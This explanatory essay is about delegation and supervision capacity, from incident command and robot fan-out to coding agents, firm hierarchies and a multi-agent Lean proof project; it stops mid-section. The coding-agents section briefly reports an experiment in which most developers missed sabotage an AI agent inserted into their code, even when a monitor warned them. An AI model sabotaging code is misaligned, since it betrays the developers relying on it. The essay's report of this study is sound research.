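A third airliner hit the Pentagon, outside Washington, at 9.37. The Incident Command System was already in use across the region, and Arlington County's fire department set up command within four minutes. Its commander could see the crash site clearly from his post. At 9.55 he ordered everyone away from the damaged section because part of it was about to collapse. That part fell two minutes later, and no rescuer was hurt.

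The Commission credited both the system and the trust between local agencies that had often worked and trained together. It also noted that Arlington had a much easier task, with one site that was near the ground and simple to close off. Even there, people turned up without being asked and the radio channels were overloaded at first. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for the system itself, but it does illustrate the value of a commander who can see the danger and reach everyone in it.

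### Evidence for the system

In 2001, the management researchers Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a study of a fire department that used this system of many fixed posts and procedures. They found that the system, though very bureaucratic, produced flexible and reliable organisations in dangerous, fast-changing conditions. They gave three main reasons. The department could build up and rearrange its structure quickly, with people switching roles as needed; crews could improvise within limits; and members took care to maintain a shared understanding of what was happening. Authority could also move informally to whoever had the right expertise, regardless of formal rank. But the study covered only one department, whose members knew the system and each other.

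Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied nine disasters to which the federal government had sent urban search and rescue teams. They found the Incident Command System useful for a range of emergency work, and most effective when its users belonged to the same professional community and were familiar with the task. In a large disaster, volunteers, hospitals, charities and city offices may have different goals, and many have never trained together. Buck and colleagues thought that trying to use one system for every part of disaster management would probably not work as intended.

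There is little evidence on whether the incident command system works. A review led by Jensen found little research directly about the system, and what there was suggested that its usefulness may be limited. Researchers can rarely compare two similar disasters, one with the system and one without. *A literature review and analysis of the incident command system* (2016) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in what researchers take the system to be, how large a disaster they have in mind, and how well people carry it out. The system could therefore work at a house fire and fail after a hurricane.

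Another possible explanation is that the system has changed for the worse. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that as the system spread from wildfires to every kind of emergency, successive revisions simplified it and let important management functions weaken. If so, some of the failures come from the simplified version rather than the original design. Wier and McAleavy, in *Icehotel or Wonderland?*, describe a literature still divided, with practitioners' accounts dismissed as anecdotes and academic critics faulted for knowing too little about real emergencies.

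The United States nevertheless requires all levels of government to use the system. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* sets minimum training for its staff who may have to manage an incident. The current course, FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics*, still follows the third edition of the national framework, from 2017. It addresses much of what went wrong in New York by advising agencies to agree on a communications plan and compatible radios before an emergency, keep an up-to-date record of every unit, and have procedures for gathering and sharing information. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) also makes it every leader's duty to communicate intent, so people following common procedures should also be told the reason for their task.

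The plan New York adopted in May 2004 did not go as far as the Commission wanted. It let two or more agencies jointly lead the response to a terrorist attack, but did not require a single command post that could direct all of them. The Commission wanted clear command, common training, and the trust that comes from training together.

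## One operator and many drones

Researchers have tried to work out how many robots one person can keep track of, partly because the US military wanted one person to run several drones. In the 2000s it usually took several people to run one. Robots are also easier to study than firefighters, because a computer can log every order and the moment a robot stops making progress. Nobody knows how many companies a fire chief in the North Tower lobby could have kept track of.

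### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in whatever compass direction the operator sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock, so its neglect time is shorter where obstacles are denser.

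Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep working:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot runs well for 60 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention. Each 70-second cycle takes ten seconds of the operator's time, so seven robots keep the operator fully occupied. The "plus one" is the robot the operator is serving while the other six run alone. A car has almost no neglect time, so one driver can manage only one car.

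Under the formula, an operator can control more robots if they are more independent or easier to instruct, but improving one can worsen the other. A robot that takes orders in formal logic might run alone for hours, yet writing the orders could take more time than the robot saves. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, but it doesn't get any more work done.

Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner than they need to. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's real ability limits what the team can achieve, and the worse the operator's estimate, the further the team falls short of that limit. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both predicted that people could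 handle more robots than they actually could.

### Robots that wait

The estimate of seven also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If they need help at random moments, several will sometimes stop together and have to wait. If the averages are still 60 and ten seconds but individual times vary randomly, a standard queueing calculation gives about 4.9 robots working at any moment instead of six, and each stopped robot waits about 16 seconds before the operator gets to it.

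The operator must also work out what has happened to each robot before helping it. Someone who steers through a robot's front camera, for example, has to remember or find out what is behind it. If this adds five seconds to each interaction, the estimate falls from seven robots to five. Olsen and Goodrich thought that this catching up was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. Software can choose which robot to show the operator next, but a program that always picks the one making the least progress will keep returning to a robot with a broken wheel.

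Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time when a robot needs help but the operator has not noticed. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Three people used each of four versions of a scheduling display. The simplest version was a table of times. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds, much like the Navy's command by negation.

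Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. They made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones, including the time operators spent solving problems. Operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger zone. Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting time, their estimates of how many drones one person could control in the busier sessions fell by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop was in the version with the veto, where operators had the least to do but still missed problems.

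One of the other versions warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones already in trouble. Three people per version are too few to rank the four displays, but the result is a warning that computer advice also takes up attention.

### A hundred vehicles in a mock town

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tried far larger numbers in its OFFSET programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the programme's last field exercise, in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

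The exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base. The commander sat in a building with no view of the vehicles and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them on a three-dimensional model of the town. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the streets for printed tags that stood for bombs, hostile fighters, intelligence and a person to capture. Some tags could "neutralise" a vehicle by radio, putting it out of the mission until a medic revived it.

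On 16 November, when official visitors came to watch, one commander had 91 real vehicles and, later, 30 simulated ones. The commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 103 different vehicles once the simulated ones had joined. Those 103 were not all out at once, and at least 12 of them must have been simulated. The largest swarm, two days later, had 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, but two commanders shared it and used only 110.

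Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software turned these readings into an estimate of workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the overload threshold.

This average covers very different shifts, and about a quarter of the estimates come from shifts with roughly 30 vehicles or fewer. On 16 November, the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates while the visitors watched. The highest rate for a whole shift, 9%, came on a rainy day when a commander ran 26 simulated vehicles from a hotel conference room. The shift with the largest swarm had no overload, though the sensors recorded only one of its two commanders. The number of vehicles was evidently a poor guide to the commander's workload.

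Adams and colleagues also could not measure visual workload, probably a major part of the job, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Both commanders had helped build the system and used it every week. The study did not score how well the swarm carried out its missions, so it is good evidence that a trained person can keep directing such a swarm for hours, but weaker evidence of how well they can do it.

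Many of the hardest moments came from breakdowns. On 17 November the radio network failed repeatedly for the first hour and a half, and each network restart required restarting every vehicle. The longest overload of the exercise, just over four minutes, came while the commander was trying to issue orders through the failing system. Later that day, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, older drones began to crash soon after take-off. The commander could not call the rest back until the position data returned a few minutes later. In another shift the data arrived at least half a minute late, and a commander recalled "flying blind" while continuing to issue orders.

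One person directed the swarm, but a team kept it running. They changed batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, watched for danger, and walked among the grounded drones to revive them.

### Choosing plays instead of movements

The commander could direct so many vehicles because the team had prepared group behaviours, or plays. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A mission plan might send groups of drones to survey the outsides of buildings in different parts of the town, and the commander started each phase with a signal. During the mission, the commander could also point to a building and order a survey. Software then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras, each vehicle planned its own route, and a drone with a low battery handed its job to another.

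The commander therefore chose the building and the moment, the software assigned the vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own path. The people who wrote the plays had already made many of the other choices. When a play works, the fan-out formula gives the number of groups an operator can direct, rather than the number of robots. With the same 60 and ten seconds, an operator could direct seven groups of ten, or 70 robots.

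Much of this advantage disappeared whenever the commander had to choose individual vehicles. In one shift, the software could not be trusted to tell real drones from simulated ones when assigning work, so the commander had to pick out only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. Both commanders said choosing single vehicles added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else. They also had no practical way to change a mission plan once it was running, so they responded to new information by ordering separate plays.

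### A language model in the commander's place

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also divide up such work. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues tested one on a simulated rescue with drones and ground robots in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (October 2026). Fire spreads through a city of 100 zones, while 14 groups of one to four people appear over time and move about. The robots have to find the people and escort them to safety.

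The model first selects which drones to hand over to a coverage protocol. The protocol then directs their flights without further instructions, sending them more often to zones that seem important. Next, the model writes tasks for the remaining robots, and an ordinary optimisation program assigns those tasks to the ground robots. When robots fail or finish, or new people appear, the software calls the model again with a fresh summary of a shared map, including how long ago a robot last observed each zone.

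Mendoza and colleagues compared this with the same system without the protocol, in which the model had to plan the search routes itself, and with earlier methods. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

| | People rescued | Average time to rescue | Calls to the model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the coverage protocol | 98.1% | 102 steps | 32 | 410,000 |
| Without it | 93.1% | 82 steps | 62 | 890,000 |
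| Best earlier method | 89% | 107 steps | 34 | 2,400,000 |

Delegating the search halved the model's work and saved slightly more people, but the rescues took longer. The average rescue time leaves out anyone the robots failed to save, so it may make the version without the protocol look better than it was. The gap in rescues is also small, since five percentage points is fewer than two of the about 35 people in a typical run, and there were only five runs. Nobody has yet tried the system on real robots.

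The age of the observations mattered as well. Another earlier method rescued only 32.5% of the people, because the model stopped searching once it had seen every zone, and people had since walked into zones it treated as empty. This resembles the unnoticed problems in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. When the summary showed which observations were old, the model sent drones back to look. More information did not always help, since giving the model the full history of the mission instead of a summary lowered the rescue rate to 83%.

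### People supervising coding agents

Many programmers now supervise several AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model and tools to work on a task over many steps. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a research organisation. Eight of them usually ran three agents at once, and most of the others ran between two and four. One developer could hand 20 small, separate jobs to agents in the cloud, but otherwise nobody had run more than eight at once.

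These numbers are closer to Graicunas's four subordinates than to a swarm of 100. Coding tasks differ, and an agent may ask a question that only someone who knows the project can answer. Developers forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or came back to find one stuck on a question they had missed. Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not edit each other's code. One developer who had let the agents' work overlap found that sorting out the differences took longer than doing the jobs in sequence.

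Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which jobs can run at the same time, logs each agent's work and shows which agents need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who each did similar short tasks with and without it. With the tool, developers finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised on average one more agent at the busiest point. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong. The tool made it easier to see that an agent had finished, but the developer still had to judge whether the work was good.

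That judgement is slow. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents write about 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about five, so a single agent writes six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read. They also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put into their code. Even when a monitoring program warned them, 56% accepted the sabotaged code. Multi-agent systems can be even harder to check. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that most such systems show the user only a final answer or a simple plan, which makes it hard to find the step that went wrong.

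### Whether better automation removes the limit

The fan-out formula alone implies that one operator could direct any number of robots if the robots could run unattended for long enough. OFFSET supports part of this argument, since its commanders could never have steered 100 vehicles one by one.

Even a long neglect time does not help much if there are enough robots. Suppose 100 robots each run alone for an hour and then need 30 seconds of individual attention. Together they take up 50 minutes of the operator's time every hour, not counting time spent checking their work. If they needed help only a tenth as often, the total would fall to about five minutes, but the operator would have to stay alert through long stretches with nothing to do. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency also make people miss problems.

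OFFSET also left out much of the checking that a real mission would need. The printed tags were easy for cameras to recognise, and software looked up what each one meant. A drone looking for real bombs or fighters would make more mistakes, which Adams and colleagues expect could add to the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the vehicles were often out of contact.

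The evidence so far suggests that once work is automated, checking results and handling exceptions limit how many machines one person can supervise. Automation can still raise that number a great deal where the tasks are alike and a machine can easily check the results. The number of coding agents a developer supervises has not risen in the same way, because reading and judging their work takes so much time.

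A developer can get around this by having other agents do the checking. Oskar Groth, who runs a one-person Mac software company, describes his setup in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026). A lead agent for each product assigns the work and brings him questions, and separate agents review the code. In five days, one product took in 662 sets of changes, or about one every three and a half minutes over eight-hour days. The count doesn't measure the quality of the code, and Groth still calls himself the bottleneck. But at that pace he can hardly have read most of the changes closely, so the agents must largely have decided whether to accept them.

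## Companies and government offices: two studies of who decides

An operator who leaves a robot alone until it gets stuck is using what managers call management by exception. Subordinates handle routine problems, and their superior deals with the rest. Firms worked this way long before operators supervised robots, and economists have tried to explain which decisions subordinates make and which they pass up. They have also studied who makes these decisions, through a survey of factories in Europe and the United States and an experiment with government purchasing officers in Pakistan.

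### Which problems go up

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, treats a hierarchy as a way to reduce the cost of expertise. Somebody in the firm has to know how to solve each problem that comes up, but training every worker to solve all of them is expensive. Workers can instead ask a manager who knows the answers, but this takes the manager's time. If workers always knew who had the answer, they could go straight to that person, as someone with a broken socket calls an electrician. When they don't, the cheapest arrangement is for workers to learn the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager who knows more. In Williamson's model, by contrast, each extra level is mainly a place where control is lost.

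In a hypothetical factory, each worker faces 1,000 problems a year. The problems are of six kinds, which make up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the total. Keeping one worker trained to handle one kind costs $4,800 a year. The manager can solve all six kinds, works 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour, and takes an hour to answer a question.

A worker who cannot handle the most common kind of problem asks the manager 400 questions a year about it. Answering them costs $16,000 of the manager's time, which is more than the cost of training the worker. Training is also cheaper for the second and third kinds, where questions would cost $10,000 and $6,000, but not for the fourth, where they would cost only $4,000. Each worker therefore learns to handle the first three kinds, solves 80% of problems alone and asks 200 questions a year. The manager has time to answer 2,000 questions a year, so she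 can supervise ten workers.

The table shows what happens if either knowledge or communication becomes cheaper:

| | Kinds each worker learns | Problems solved without help | Questions per worker | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 80% | 200 | 10 |
| Training costs $3,200 instead of $4,800 | 4 | 90% | 100 | 20 |
| An answer takes 30 minutes instead of an hour | 2 | 65% | 350 | about 11 |

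Cheaper training moves decisions down the hierarchy, as would a database in which workers could look up the answers. When answers come faster, it is no longer worth teaching workers to solve the third kind of problem, so decisions move up.

The effect of faster answers on the span of control is harder to predict, since workers ask more questions but each takes less time. If an answer took 36 minutes, the manager could supervise only nine workers, fewer than at the start. In general, suppose a worker who passed up every problem would take up a fraction h of the manager's time, and workers actually solve a fraction F of their problems alone. Then

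span of control = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − F)).

At the start, h is 0.5 and F is 0.8, which gives ten workers.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the two effects with an ambassador and a nurse. A century ago, ambassadors to distant countries could decide even matters of war and peace, because asking their government took too long. Now ministers at home can make those decisions. Over the same period, nurses have gained authority because they can look up what they need to diagnose and treat many patients who once had to see a doctor.

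The model assumes that workers and managers want the same thing, and that workers can tell when a problem is beyond them. General von Kameke could not tell at Spicheren, and neither could the emergency operators who gave the standard advice on 11 September.

### A survey of factories

In the summer of 2006, a team at the London School of Economics interviewed plant managers by telephone about how their firms worked. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers from about 950 manufacturing firms with a marketing company's records of the technology each firm used. The firms had 50 to 5,000 employees and were in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance.

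The study compares three technologies. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a company's records of stocks, orders, machine failures, staff and money in one database. For example, if a fire closes a factory's filter supplier, the plant manager can see which customers' orders are at risk, give them the remaining filters and look for another supplier, without asking headquarters. Software for computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) similarly helps workers on the factory floor make decisions themselves. Intranets are private data networks that connect a firm's sites and make it easier to ask headquarters for a decision.

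A shared database could also make communication easier, so Bloom and colleagues separately surveyed information technology managers at 431 firms about how their firms used ERP. About three-quarters agreed that ERP gave senior managers more and better information, but only about a third agreed that it helped them send information and instructions to employees faster.

To measure plant managers' autonomy, the interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters. They also asked who in practice decided whether to hire a permanent shop-floor worker, introduce a new product or change sales and marketing. They scored each of these three answers from one, if headquarters made all the decisions, to five, if the plant manager did. Bloom and colleagues put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them. For workers, the interviewers asked who set the pace of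 work and who allocated tasks. Workers counted as autonomous only if they mostly decided both, which was true in fewer than 8% of firms.

Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with intranets. Each difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, after allowing for size, industry, country, education and other factors. If autonomy follows a bell curve, a difference of that size would move a plant manager from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile with ERP, or to about the 42nd with an intranet. In firms that used CAD/CAM, workers were about ten percentage points more likely to be autonomous, and plant managers directly supervised about 28% more people, or about two more than the typical six or seven. Intranets were also associated with less autonomy for workers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

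The results for CAD/CAM are the least certain because few firms used it. In the sample of 614 firms for which Bloom and colleagues measured workers' autonomy, average use was 3%, equivalent to about 18 fully equipped firms.

Other theories also link technology to the level at which people make decisions. Better systems might help plants coordinate with each other directly, so they need headquarters less. They might give headquarters enough information to stop relying on people whose aims differ from its own. Or machines might take over the routine choices that workers used to make. Only the theory about the costs of knowledge and communication fits both main results:

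| What technology changes | Effect of ERP or CAD/CAM | Effect of intranets |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of knowledge and communication | Decisions move down | Decisions move up |
| Ease of coordination between plants | Decisions move down | Decisions move down |
| What headquarters can see | Decisions move up | Decisions move up |
| Number of routine choices left to workers | Decisions move up | No clear prediction |
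| *What the survey found* | *Decisions move down* | *Decisions move up* |

Bloom and colleagues did not assign the technology at random, so firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been more willing to buy them good software. They therefore used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest ERP company, is based. Firms nearer Walldorf were more likely to have ERP. If distance from Walldorf affects plant managers' autonomy only through its effect on ERP use, comparing near and distant firms shows how ERP changes that autonomy.

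By this method, ERP raised plant managers' autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, ten times the estimate from the simple comparison. It is hard to believe that a database has so large an effect. The estimate rests on 161 firms, and distance predicts ERP use only weakly, so the calculation can magnify small errors. A similar method for intranets combined differences between countries in the price of data lines with how heavily each industry relied on those lines. It gave an effect of −2.8 standard deviations and had the same weakness. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that distance and prices predicted use of the technologies less well than they would have liked.

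ERP was associated with more autonomy and intranets with less, and this difference in direction is better evidence for Garicano's theory than the size of either estimate. A general liking for technology cannot explain the difference, because firms with ERP were somewhat more likely to have an intranet too. The survey therefore makes Garicano's prediction more credible but leaves the size of the effects uncertain.

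Some firms give AI tools to junior staff, who can then answer questions they used to take to a senior colleague. On Garicano's reasoning, this should move decisions down the hierarchy. Other firms give the tools to senior staff, who can then deal with more of the questions that reach them, and by the same reasoning this should move decisions up. There is still little direct evidence of which has happened more.

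*The Organizational Transmission of AI*, by Makridis, draws on surveys of more than 30,000 American employees up to early 2026. By then, more than 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among employees who managed nobody. This doesn't show who made the decisions, because leaders might have used the time AI saved to make more decisions themselves or to prepare better instructions for others. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports on a theoretical model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that challenges the common belief that automation will give lower-level managers more authority.

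Managers' own interests also affect what a firm does with AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which 2,000 British and American managers watched short videos. Those who saw evidence that AI displaces workers were much less willing to adopt or promote it than those who saw an unrelated video. The experiment measured intentions, not what the managers later did.

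### The right to decide and the power to decide

A superior often depends on a subordinate who wants something different and whose work is hard to observe. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the superior and the agent is the subordinate (a person here, not a computer program). A plant manager may want an impressive new machine that the owners would rather not pay for, and may be the only person who knows whether the old one still works. The owners can investigate, offer a bonus or make the decision themselves, but each option has drawbacks.

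In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separated two things that people often mean by authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate's proposal. But a superior who knows too little about the proposal may approve it anyway, because the alternatives could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority.

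An example with invented figures illustrates their model. A superior faces 100 decisions and has time to investigate 20 of them. The subordinate, working separately, finds a good option in 40% of cases. The superior gains $100 from their own choice but an average of $60 from the subordinate's favourite, because their aims differ. If neither knows enough to act, nothing happens and the superior gains nothing.

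The superior has formal authority over all 100 decisions but really makes only 20, worth $2,000. The subordinate has a proposal in 32 of the other 80 cases, and the superior approves them all, which adds $1,920. Nothing happens in the remaining 48. The subordinate therefore makes more of the decisions than the superior does.

If the superior gives up formal authority and the subordinate works no harder, the superior loses $320, because the subordinate now decides the eight cases that both have investigated. But a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If the share of cases in which the subordinate finds a good option rises from 40% to 70%, the superior gets $4,800 by delegating, up from $3,920 with formal authority. Delegation would be a mistake if the superior could investigate half of the cases, because the superior would get $6,200 by keeping formal authority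 and $5,700 by giving it away, even with the subordinate's extra effort.

A superior who is short of time has more to gain from delegating. Aghion and Tirole also explain how subordinates can gain real authority without formal delegation. A superior may have too many subordinates or too little time before someone must act. Several superiors may have to agree before they can intervene, or one may have built a reputation for leaving small matters alone. In Cuba in 1962, the Soviet generals who shot down the American U-2 had no formal authority to fire, but their commander was missing and the plane would soon have been gone.

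Formal authority also affects what a subordinate tells his superior. If their aims differ a lot, the subordinate may hide information that the superior could use to overrule him. If their aims are close, the superior's right to decide can encourage the subordinate to share what he knows.

### Purchasing officers in Punjab

The government of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, has thousands of offices that buy their own everyday supplies. Each has a purchasing officer who chooses what to buy and from whom. An official in a separate accounts office, whom economists call the monitor, must normally approve each purchase before the government pays for it. This is meant to prevent waste and theft, but a monitor can also keep asking for documents or leave a request unanswered for months.

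For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to test changes to these rules among 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts. They randomly divided the officers into four groups. The first group received more autonomy, which meant that officers could spend more petty cash without prior approval and that monitors could demand only documents on a fixed list for other purchases. The second could earn bonuses for getting good value for money. The third received both autonomy and bonuses, and the fourth continued under the old rules.

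An officer might pay less by buying something worse. Bandiera and colleagues therefore studied simple goods, such as paper and pens, whose quality depends on features that a buyer can list. Officers in all four groups recorded these features along with the price. This let the researchers compare what officers paid for nearly the same item, so switching to thinner paper did not count as a saving.

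Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without reducing quality. Bonuses alone made little difference on average, and officers who received both did about as well as those with autonomy alone. On these averages, the government would have gained more by relaxing its control than by paying bonuses.

The effects of autonomy and bonuses depended on the monitor. Some monitors approved purchases throughout the year, while others let many requests wait until the end of the financial year. Autonomy lowered prices most where monitors were slow, because it let officers avoid much of the delay. Suppliers who may wait months for payment have a reason to charge more, and some may refuse to sell to the government at all. Bonuses lowered prices only where monitors did not cause delays. An officer seeking a bonus can compare more shops, but that does little good if the monitor's delays are the main reason for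 the high price.

The government thus had two principal-agent problems, because both the purchasing officers and the monitors who checked them might waste money. A slow monitor may have wanted bribes, feared blame for approving a bad purchase or had too much to do. The experiment did not need to establish the reason, because the cost to the government was similar in each case. It also gave purchasing officers no new knowledge about suppliers. Many officers could evidently have paid less before if the approval process had allowed it.

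The results cover cheap, standard goods in one province, and officers knew that someone was recording what they paid. Autonomy might work less well for a bridge or a hospital building, where prices are hard to compare and a single corrupt contract can cost more than years of overpriced paper.

### What subordinates may do with authority

The usual case against delegation is that subordinates will use it for their own benefit. A purchasing officer can buy from a cousin, and a division head can hire more staff than the division needs. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is the loss from giving up control, and it grows as the aims of superior and subordinate diverge. In the example with 100 decisions, if the subordinate's choices were worth only $30 to the superior instead of $60, delegating would yield $2,700 and keeping formal authority $2,960.

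Checks from above can reduce corruption. In a 2007 study, the economist Benjamin Olken tested this in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. He told some villages, chosen at random, that government auditors were certain to inspect their project. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the roads should have cost. Telling villages that an audit was certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points.

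This result is compatible with the one from Punjab. Olken's auditors did not have to approve each load of gravel before the village could buy it, so their checks did not hold up the work. A monitor who must approve each purchase can prevent theft, but can also delay every honest officer. Audits after the event suit cases where the superior can still measure the result and punish the person responsible. They are of little use when the harm is irreversible, which is why governments put locks on nuclear weapons.

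Honest and hard-working subordinates can also make bad decisions for the organisation if they ignore their effects on each other. Prussian generals did this in August 1870, when they won their own battles but spoiled Moltke's plan for a larger one. In a company, a division may design a product that suits its customers but shares no parts with the company's other products.

### When coordination needs a central decision

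Many people conclude that if units need to coordinate, someone must be in charge of them all. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) quotes the American politician Jim Ramstad, who argued after the attacks of September 2001 that the intelligence agencies had to coordinate better and that the country therefore needed an overall director of national intelligence.

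*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the conclusion does not always follow, using a model of a company with two divisions. Each manager knows what would suit local customers, and nobody else can check. A division does better when its decision fits local conditions and when it matches the other division's decision. Managers care more about their own division than about the other. Either headquarters hears reports from both managers and decides, or the managers talk to each other and then decide for themselves.

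Suppose two divisions each choose the size of a part. Size 5 would suit the customers of division A best, and size 15 would suit those of division B. Each division loses the square of the distance from its ideal size, plus the square of the gap between the two sizes, because different parts cost more to make and store. With these invented figures, the company's losses are:

| Who decides | Sizes chosen | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total loss |
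|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager, ignoring the other division | 5 and 15 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Headquarters, with accurate reports | 9 and 11 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Selfish managers who know both ideal sizes | 8.3 and 11.7 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Headquarters, after A claims its ideal size is 0 | 6 and 9 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The selfish managers do nearly as well as a fully informed headquarters because a mismatch hurts each of them too, so they compromise without being ordered to. They compromise more when coordination matters more. If the gap between the sizes does ten times as much harm, the total loss is about 50 when the managers decide and 49 when headquarters does.

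Headquarters does worse than the managers if it believes A's exaggerated report. A has a reason to exaggerate because headquarters will pull the size of A's part towards B's. A sensible headquarters expects this and discounts what both managers tell it. In the model, managers can then convey only rough information, such as whether they need a small or a large part, so headquarters has to decide without the details.

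When coordination matters more, headquarters gives less weight to what each division needs, so managers have to exaggerate more to have the same effect. But the managers also pay more attention to each other, and talk between them becomes more informative. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* therefore reaches the surprising result that letting divisions decide can be better even when coordination is extremely important.

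Central decisions work better when managers care mainly about their own divisions and coordination matters enough for their selfishness to do harm. According to Alonso and colleagues, managers also give more information to a neutral headquarters than to each other, so headquarters can know more about local conditions overall than either manager does. Hayek's man on the spot still knows his own surroundings best, but he may know less about his neighbour's than headquarters does. Letting one division decide for both works best if that division has more of the private information, its manager is not too selfish and coordination matters a great deal.

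The model supports Moltke's decision to assign the roads himself in 1870, when Steinmetz cared mostly about his own army. It is less useful for understanding the Marne, because both arrangements in the model require that people can talk before they decide, and the German commanders there often could not.

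## AI agents formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

In Alonso and colleagues' model, headquarters cannot check what a division manager says about local customers. A superior who could easily check every piece of work would have much less need to trust whoever did it. Mathematics comes close to this, because a computer can check a proof written out in enough detail. In 2026 the company Anthropic twice had teams of AI agents write such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, first with dozens of agents and then with 1,000. All of them ran on versions of its AI model, Claude.

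Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. His proof is 129 pages long, but it leaves out steps that experts find obvious and relies on much earlier work. Formalising it means writing out the whole proof, including the missing steps and the earlier mathematics, in a form a computer can check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a community project to do this, funded from 2024 to 2029.

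Both of Anthropic's teams used Lean, a programming language for proofs. A statement in Lean works like a precise specification, and a proof is code that meets it. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects a wrong proof, whether a professor, a beginner or a machine wrote it. People can also build on statements that nobody has proved yet. If Lean accepts a proof that A follows from B and C, that step holds no matter who later proves B and C, or how. But Lean checks only the logic, so if someone writes down the wrong statement, Lean will still accept a correct proof of it.

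### The first run

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from a Columbia University research group, adds that the agents repeated each other's work. About 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

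The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his colleagues at Columbia had built for this kind of work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's basic unit, a card, which holds one statement in Lean, a description in ordinary language, and a proof once someone has supplied one. Nobody can edit a statement after publishing it, which protects the work that others have built on it.

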